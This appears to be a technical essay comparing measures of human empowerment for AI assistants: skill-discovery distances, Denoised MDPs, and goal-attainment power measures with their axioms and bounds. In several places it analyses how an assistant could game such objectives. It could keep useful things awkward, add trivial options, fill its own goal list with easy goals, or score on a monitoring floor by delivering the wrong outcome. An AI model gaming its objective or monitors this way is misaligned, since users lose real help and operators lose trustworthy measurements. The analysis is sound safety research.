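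Denoised MDPs, a method from 2022, separates control from value explicitly. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards used here. The method sorts information about the world along two lines, whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. For the person in the house, the four groups might be:

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
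|---|---|---|
| The person can control it | Door | Lamp colour |
| The person cannot control it | Rain on the garden | Static on the camera image |

The aim is to keep the door and remove the rest. Removing the rain is safe if the rain only adds to or subtracts from the person's reward, because then it never changes which action is best. If the rain determines whether the person wants the door open, the model has to keep it. Mutual information already removes the bottom row, because the person's actions carry no information about it. Removing the lamp requires a reward. Bastankhah and colleagues note that methods of this kind also have to learn a full model of the environment before they can discard anything, which makes them hard to scale.

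### Whether an assistant could stretch the distance

In the experiments with LSD, CSD and METRA, agents trained in worlds whose rules stayed the same. An assistant changes what the person's actions do, so it can change some of these distances. The table applies each measure to an assistant. Its entries follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

| Distance | Trivial change that could score highly | Useful help that could score little |
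|---|---|---|
| State vector (LSD) | Sliding a picture frame 10 metres along a wall | Unlocking a bolt that moves one centimetre |
| Difficulty (CSD) | A lamp that turns gold only after a rare sequence of presses | Making a stiff door easy to open |
| Time (METRA) | A lamp that fades through 1,000 shades, one per press | A shortcut from the hall to the street |
| Language (LGSD) | An effect with a striking description | A repair that the description omits |
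| Reward (bisimulation) | Anything the reward function wrongly values | Anything it leaves out |

Difficulty is a poor distance for scoring an assistant's help because it shrinks as the person succeeds more often. If a person manages to open a stiff door on 1 step in 100, the change has a negative log-probability of 6.6 bits. If an assistant repairs the door and the person then opens it on every second step, the figure falls to 1 bit. This decline helps an agent that is learning by itself, because it pushes the agent on to new skills. But an assistant would lose most of its credit for the repair, and would gain by keeping useful things slightly awkward to use.

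Temporal distance has a similar defect. If the street is 100 steps from the hall and the assistant finds a 10-step route, choosing between the two places counts for less because they are now closer together. The lamp's 1,000 shades put the two ends of its range 999 presses apart, so choosing between those shades counts for more than choosing between the street and the hall.

A designer could measure all distances before the assistant acts and keep them fixed. The shortcut would then no longer reduce the score, and slowing down an existing lamp would no longer raise it. But the fixed measure would have no reliable distance for states that only the assistant can bring about, such as a colour the lamp had never shown.

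METRA also represents one-way changes poorly, because its encoder uses distances that are the same in both directions, so the shorter direction sets the limit. Knocking over a vase takes one step, so the encoder can place the states before and after at most 1 apart, even though restoring the vase may be impossible. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too restrictive where transitions are highly asymmetric, and suggest a distance that can differ by direction. This matters for an assistant because many of the changes people would most like to prevent are irreversible.

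Of these measures, only bisimulation with a correct reward function can assign exactly zero to every cosmetic effect, however large, slow or rare the assistant makes it.

### An agent's own codes and a person's buttons

A skill-discovery agent draws the code, acts on it, and learns to make the code easy to infer from its behaviour. A person using an assistant presses buttons for their own reasons, without trying to be decodable, and the assistant decides what the buttons do. The Ant's poses therefore show that training for distinguishability can find trivial differences when these are the easiest to produce, but not how often an assistant would find them. That depends on which differences the assistant can most easily connect to the person's actions.

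The Ant also has no goals, so skill discovery lacks the partial protection that a person's own aims give to measures of effective empowerment.

The difference also matters when controls change. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that if two states differ only in which button does what, the best skills compensate for the difference. If "jump" and "crouch" swap buttons, the agent presses the other button. They rightly count this as an advantage, since the agent has nothing to relearn. But a distance between outcomes doesn't include the considerable effort a person would need to relearn a scrambled keyboard.

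Nor do the formulas carry over unchanged. LSD and METRA reward movement in the direction of $z$, but a button has no direction. A closer equivalent for an assistant would compare the outcomes of each action with the outcomes overall:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[W_d\big(p(s' \mid a),\, p(s')\big)\Big]$$

If two buttons are pressed equally often and reliably lead to places 10 metres apart, this measure gives 5, the same as LSD's score for the hall. It would give an assistant little credit for a thousand nearly identical cup positions, but would still reward the sliding picture frame.

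These distances also succeed partly because of how researchers test them. For Ant and Humanoid, researchers usually count how many squares of floor the agent visits, and a robot that crosses the room is plainly more useful than one that only strikes poses. What people want in these worlds tends to be far away, hard to do or slow to reach, so all three distances roughly match how much an outcome matters. They may match it less well in a house, where a person may care most about a bolt that moves one centimetre.

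## Scoring the attainment of goals instead of distinct outcomes

Bisimulation was the only distance in the last section that could ignore every cosmetic effect, and it needed a reward to do so. A list of goals requires less information, because its writer has to say what people might want but not which of these things a particular person wants now. Heitzig and Potham (2025) built a measure of a person's power on such a list in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), they derived a revised version of the measure from axioms.

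### Capability and individual power

A goal $g$ is a set of states. "Door open" is the set of all states in which the door is open, whatever colour the lamp is. The person's capability to attain $g$ from state $s$ is

$$C(s, g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[C(s', g)\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

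This is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 90% chance of reaching it in exactly two steps counts as 0.88. The average over next states $s'$ depends on the assistant's policy and on how the person would act if they wanted $g$. The assistant therefore needs a model of how people would act under each goal, but it never guesses which goal the person has.

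Individual power combines the capabilities for every goal in the goal family $\mathcal{G}$:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} C(s, g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

If the person can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty and without delay, their power is $\log_2 k$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$ makes unreliable goals count for less. At $\zeta = 2$, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits. At $\zeta = 1$, both cases give 1 bit.

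The assistant's full objective combines individual power across people and over time, with extra weight on those who have the least power. Heitzig and Potham have the assistant maximise this objective only softly, so the assistant usually but not always picks the highest-scoring action. They expect the measure to miss some aspects of power, and a full maximiser might drive those aspects to undesirable values.

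### What the axioms fix

The axioms for capability are fairly mild. Capability depends only on how likely each course of events is. It is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, 1 when the goal already holds, and less than 1 otherwise. Before the goal holds, capability depends on the capabilities one step later and rises if any of those rise. If two states lead to the same next state with the same probability, the capability of that next state cannot affect which of the two ranks higher. Many formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest.

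The axioms for individual power determine more of the formula.

| Requirement | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|
| Power depends on the capabilities and not on which goals they belong to. Raising any capability raises power. A goal that is equally attainable in two states does not affect their ranking. Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. | Power is an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal |
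| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Each term grows faster than the capability itself |
| Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor leaves rankings unchanged | Each term is $C^\zeta$, with $\zeta > 1$ |
| If two worlds do not interact and each goal combines one from either world, power adds | The outer function is a logarithm |

The second requirement is the most debatable. Suppose someone is equally likely to want a door open or shut, and a faulty mechanism gives them the position they want half the time. An assistant then makes opening certain and shutting impossible. Their chance of getting what they want is still 50%, but the sum of squares rises from 0.5 to 1, so their power rises by one bit.

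The axioms do not determine the size of $\zeta$. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, for symmetry. If a person can bring about any of $k$ outcomes, their power is $\log_2 k$. If chance picks one of the $k$ outcomes whatever the person does, their power is $(1 - \zeta)\log_2 k$, which equals $-\log_2 k$ only when $\zeta = 2$. But elsewhere in the paper they require every state to belong to some goal, so the person always attains at least one goal and power cannot be negative. The argument for 2 therefore applies only if that requirement is dropped.

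### People who make mistakes

Because the measure includes a model of the person, it can count options that are too numerous or confusing to use as a loss. Suppose the assistant offers a menu of $k$ options, each leading to a different goal, and the person is Boltzmann-rational with parameter $\beta$. They pick the right option with probability $e^\beta / (e^\beta + k - 1)$, and power is highest at

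$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

For $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has about 19 options and gives 2.40 bits of power. With 1,000 options, the person finds the right one only 2% of the time, and power falls to −1.36 bits. Negative values are possible here because the person has attained no goal at the start. Empowerment, by contrast, rises from 4.25 to 9.97 bits between the same two menus. Measuring power instead limits some kinds of inflation, since an assistant that adds hundreds of trivial options to one menu also makes the useful ones harder to find.

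The measure can also justify asking for confirmation. Suppose a person chooses between two tasks for the assistant and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, their capability for each task is 0.89 if the assistant acts at once, and 0.96 if it asks them to confirm and starts again when the two answers differ. A second request would lower capability slightly, because the added delay would outweigh the reduction in errors. The 2025 paper recommended two requests in the same situation because its formula left out the delay in the final, successful round.

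These results depend on how accurately the assistant models the person. If it assumes that people never make mistakes, it will offer the long menu and skip the confirmation.

### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect this measure to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. They treat the person's goal $G$ as a random draw from the goal family, with all $N$ goals equally likely. Goal revelation is $I(G; \xi)$, the information that the course of events $\xi$ gives an observer about the goal. Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

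$$B \;\le\; I(G; \xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}$$

The first is a floor calculated from individual power. Let $p = 2^{W}/N$, the average of $C^\zeta$ over the goals. If $p$ is at least $1/N$, then

$$B = \log_2 N - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. For smaller $p$ the floor is zero.

The floor follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result. Suppose an observer watches what happens and guesses that the person wanted whatever goal they attained. The guess is never ambiguous, because the theorem requires that no course of events attains two goals, and it is right at least a share $p$ of the time. After the guess, the uncertainty about whether it is right is at most $h(p)$ bits. If it is wrong, $N - 1$ other goals remain, which adds at most $(1-p)\log_2(N-1)$ bits. Subtracting both from the original $\log_2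 N$ bits gives the floor.

The second step holds because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. The argument is more complicated when the person reacts to events. Suppose events are pure noise, and the person waves if the first event matches their goal. Someone watching the events learns about the goal only if they also see whether the person waved. The usual data-processing inequality does not cover this case, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information, written with an arrow, which counts only the information that actions provide about the states that follow them.

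The last step is the simplest. Empowerment is the maximum over every way of behaving, including the way this person actually behaves.

All four quantities can differ in a single example. A person in a hall wants to enter one of four rooms, and each room is equally likely to be the one they want. Their control panel lets them choose a room, ring a bell and set a lamp to one of four colours. They choose the room they want, ring the bell at random half the time, and never touch the lamp. Someone has swapped the buttons for two of the rooms without their knowledge.

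| Quantity | Bits | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Attainment floor | 0.21 | Only rooms that the person wanted and reached |
| Information about the goal | 2 | The room, including the two swapped ones |
| Information the actions carry | 3 | The room and the bell |
| Empowerment | 5 | The room, the bell and the lamp |

Repairing the two buttons raises the first row to 2 bits and leaves the other three unchanged. Removing the lamp changes only the last row.

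No bound holds in the other direction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the board of useless toggles to show that empowerment can be large while the other three quantities are zero. The lower bound can also be loose. In their random environments, it averaged 0.27 bits, while the actual information about the goal averaged 0.50 bits.

Goal revelation can be low because different behaviours lead to the same outcome, as when both buttons do nothing, or because people with different goals behave alike. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal, even if everybody gets what they want.

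### Ninety per cent to zero

Suppose there are two goals, and an interface delivers the one the person wants 90% of the time. In the other 10% it fails in the same way whichever goal they had. An observer can identify the goal exactly from a successful attempt and learns nothing about it from a failure, so goal revelation is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ bits. Now suppose the two outcomes are swapped, so that a person who wants either goal gets the other one 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the swap can still identify the goal from every attempt that doesn't fail, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, even though the person never gets what they want.

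| Interface | Goal revelation | Goal attained | Attainment floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Swapped | 0.9 bits | 0% | 0 bits |

The proof covers any number of equally likely goals. Each goal produces a probability distribution over courses of events. Goal revelation depends only on the collection of these distributions, but attainment also depends on which goal produces each one. So no formula that uses goal revelation alone can guarantee any attainment.

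The same symmetry is harmless in skill discovery, because the agent invents its own codes and has no stake in which code produces which behaviour. It matters for a person with a goal, who needs a command to produce the intended outcome. Reddy and colleagues tried to detect scrambled controls by assuming that scrambling makes people's commands noisier. Scoring whether people attain their goals detects scrambling even if they press every button with perfect precision.

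The effect of a swap may be temporary, however, because once the person notices it, they can press the other button and attain their goal 90% of the time again. A capability score based on an accurate model of the person would be zero at first and recover as they learned. It would therefore reflect the loss during relearning, which empowerment does not. If the model represented people as adapting at once, the score would never fall.

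### Two goals or sixteen

Capability depends entirely on the list of goals. The table shows this for the door and the lamp with 8 colours, using $\zeta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The door is closed at first, a single action can set both objects, and the person makes no mistakes. In the last column, the assistant leaves the door jammed and gives the lamp 8 more colours, as in the discussion of hand-chosen outcomes.

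| Goal family | Door works | Door jammed | Door jammed, 8 more colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open, door closed | 0.99 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Every state | 3.97 bits | 2.97 bits | 3.97 bits |
| Both of these together | 4.14 bits | 3.15 bits | 4.06 bits |

If the only goals are "open" and "closed", power is about 1 bit, and only freeing the door increases it. If every state is a goal, power is about 4 bits, and adding new colours increases it as much as freeing the door does, just as under full-state empowerment. Adding "open" and "closed" to the list of all states makes freeing the door worth only slightly more than adding colours, because two goals contribute little to a sum over so many.

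The axiom about worlds that do not interact gives the same figures. If the door alone provides 1 bit of power and the lamp alone provides 3, the two together must provide 4. (With discounting this is only approximate, because setting both at once takes a single step.) But the lamp provides 3 bits only if each colour is a separate goal. If the only goal concerning the lamp is "any colour", it provides $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, and the axiom still holds. The axiom requires power to add up for whatever goals the family contains, but does not determine which goals it should contain.

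Heitzig and Potham also compare power with empowerment for a person who makes one choice, never errs, and has each possible outcome as a separate goal. With $\zeta = 1$, power is at least as large as empowerment. For the three targets in the earlier comparison of information with reward, which a skill reaches 77% of the time, power is $\log_2(3 \times 23/30) = 1.20$ bits and empowerment is 0.57 bits. In a deterministic world the two are equal, so a thousand positions for a cup on a small disc count as fully toward power as they do toward empowerment.

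This doesn't contradict the chain of inequalities, in which the floor $B$ cannot exceed empowerment but power can. For the three targets, the floor is also 0.57 bits, so every inequality in the chain holds with equality.

### Who writes the list

One option is for the designers to write the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham did this for the learning experiment in their 2025 paper, in which a locked door separated a simulated person from part of a small grid. Each goal was to reach one of the open cells. In all five training runs, the assistant learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing which cell the person wanted to reach. This is a good result for such a simple objective. But the list contained only positions, so it would have excluded any cosmetic effects in advance, much as a position sensor does.

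A general-purpose assistant would need a far longer list. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive it from language models, which have learned a great deal about what people in general want. This would not require data about any one person's goals, but someone would have to decide when two wishes count as one. A model prompted to list what people want from a house might produce forty ways to light the living room and one wish to get out of the front door. An assistant that could provide either would then score 5.32 bits for the lighting and 0 for the exit.

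This is hard to fix because, under the axioms, no goal can count for more than another. As an extension, Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the sum with an average weighted by how likely each goal is, and updating the weights as the assistant learns about the person. A designer could then give the front door more weight. But as the assistant learned more, this method would become more like the goal inference that empowerment was meant to replace.

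An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes doing without a separate list. It acknowledges that a list can distort the measure, because some goals come in many more variations than others or are much broader, and that someone could manipulate it. The alternative is to make every state a goal. If every state can be reached by only one route, power then follows a simple recursion:

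$$2^{W(s)} = 1 + \gamma^{\zeta} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)^{\zeta}\, 2^{W(s')}$$

Here $p(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the person reaches $s'$ next if they try to. The formula also takes less computation, since it needs no sum over goals.

When several routes lead to the same state, Heitzig and Potham keep the formula but reinterpret each goal as a particular sequence of future states. This brings back the inflation from using histories as outcomes. On the endless grid, the formula counts 3,906 sequences of up to five steps. Without discounting, this gives 11.93 bits, about twice the empowerment over the final cell.

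Counting distinct outcomes also makes power depend on how finely someone describes the world. If a designer replaces the lamp's 8 colours with 80 shades, the power from the door and lamp together rises from about 4 bits to about 7.3. The 2025 paper rejected single-state goals partly for this reason, warning in a footnote that they would behave badly as the world model became more detailed. The appendix removes the list of goals, but its measure depends on the list of states in the same way.

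### An assistant that influences its own goal list

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant which maximises capability can game the choice of goal family. They leave their analysis of this problem, and a proposed architectural change to prevent it, to a companion manuscript. Heitzig and Potham similarly worry that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and goal sets, and so lead to "wishful thinking".

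Under this formula, an assistant with any influence over the list of goals would benefit from filling it with easy ones. Adding a goal that the person can attain always raises the sum. Removing one that the person cannot attain would not help the assistant, because that goal already contributes zero. A thousand entries of the form "lamp at brightness 417" would be worth about 10 bits if the person could set the lamp reliably.

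The assistant might do this without intending to. Suppose it learns its goal family from records of what people ask for, and it responds promptly to requests about lighting but badly to requests about the door. People will ask about lighting more often, so the records will contain a growing variety of lighting goals. Training an encoder and an assistant jointly has the same problem. Fixing the list of goals before deployment would prevent this, but the list would omit any goals its designers failed to foresee.

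Errors in the assistant's model of the person can also inflate measured capability. If the assistant comes to believe that people are more competent than they are, the measure rises even if nobody in the house becomes more capable.

### A floor calculated from logs

Capabilities are hard to check in a deployed system, because they concern what would have happened if the person had wanted something else. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second lower bound on goal revelation, the satisfaction floor, which needs only two averages from past sessions. One is $\bar P$, the share of sessions in which the person attained the goal they were pursuing. The other is $\bar K$, the average number of goals on the list that a session satisfied, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. If the list has $N$ goals, a goal picked at random is satisfied with probability $q = \bar K / N$. The floor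 is

$$I(G; \xi) \ge \bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{q} + (1 - \bar P)\log_2 \frac{1 - \bar P}{1 - q}$$

The right-hand side measures how much the success rate when a goal is pursued differs from the success rate by chance. Unlike the first lower bound, this one allows goals to overlap.

Suppose the list has 16 goals and an average session satisfies 2 of them, so that $q$ is 12.5%.

| Pursued goal attained | Goals satisfied per session | Satisfaction floor |
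|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 1.72 bits |
| 50% | 2 | 0.60 bits |
| 12.5% | 2 | 0 bits |
| 0% | 2 | 0.19 bits |
| 100% | 16 | 0 bits |

If an update to the assistant moved the figures from the first row to the second, the operator would have a warning that outcomes now depended less reliably on what people were trying to do. The number of satisfied goals alone would not show this, because it is the same in both rows.

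In the fourth row, people never get what they pursue, but the floor is above zero because such consistent failure also reveals something about the goal. An operator therefore has to check whether $\bar P$ is above or below chance. In the fifth row, everyone gets everything on the list, and the floor is zero because what happens no longer depends on what anyone wants. That may be a loss of control, but most users would hardly complain about it.

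The logs also have to record which goal each person was pursuing, which is often the hardest thing to find out. The theorem assumes that all goals are equally common, which is seldom true of real requests. Suppose 90% of people want a door open, 10% want it shut, and the assistant keeps it open whatever they do. The formula gives 0.53 bits for the unadjusted figures, although nobody has any influence. Weighting the sessions so that each goal counts equally corrects the result to 0.

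Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the floor for monitoring and advise against training on it, because rewarding a system for its score corrupts the measurement. An assistant trained this way could earn more reward by steering people towards goals that are easy to label as satisfied. A worse problem with using the formula as a training target is that, when there are two goals and exactly one is satisfied in each session, an assistant that always delivers the wrong one scores 1 bit, the same as an assistant that always delivers the right one.

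### What a list of goals gives up

Supporters of empowerment can reasonably reply that naming goals gives up some of its neutrality and leaves people whose goals are not listed unprotected. If the goals are "door open" and "door closed", an assistant can let the lamp fail, or take its bulb for another room, without lowering its score, even if a photographer needs the light. An empowerment measure over the full state would count that loss. Requiring the goals to cover every state does not help the photographer, since the door is already either open or closed in every state.

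Empowerment was never entirely neutral, though, because someone always had to choose the outcome variable. A designer who can write down "open" and "closed" could instead score empowerment over the door alone, which would also leave out the lamp. Scoring attainment has the advantage of also detecting swapped buttons and menus too long to use, provided that the assistant's model of the person is right.
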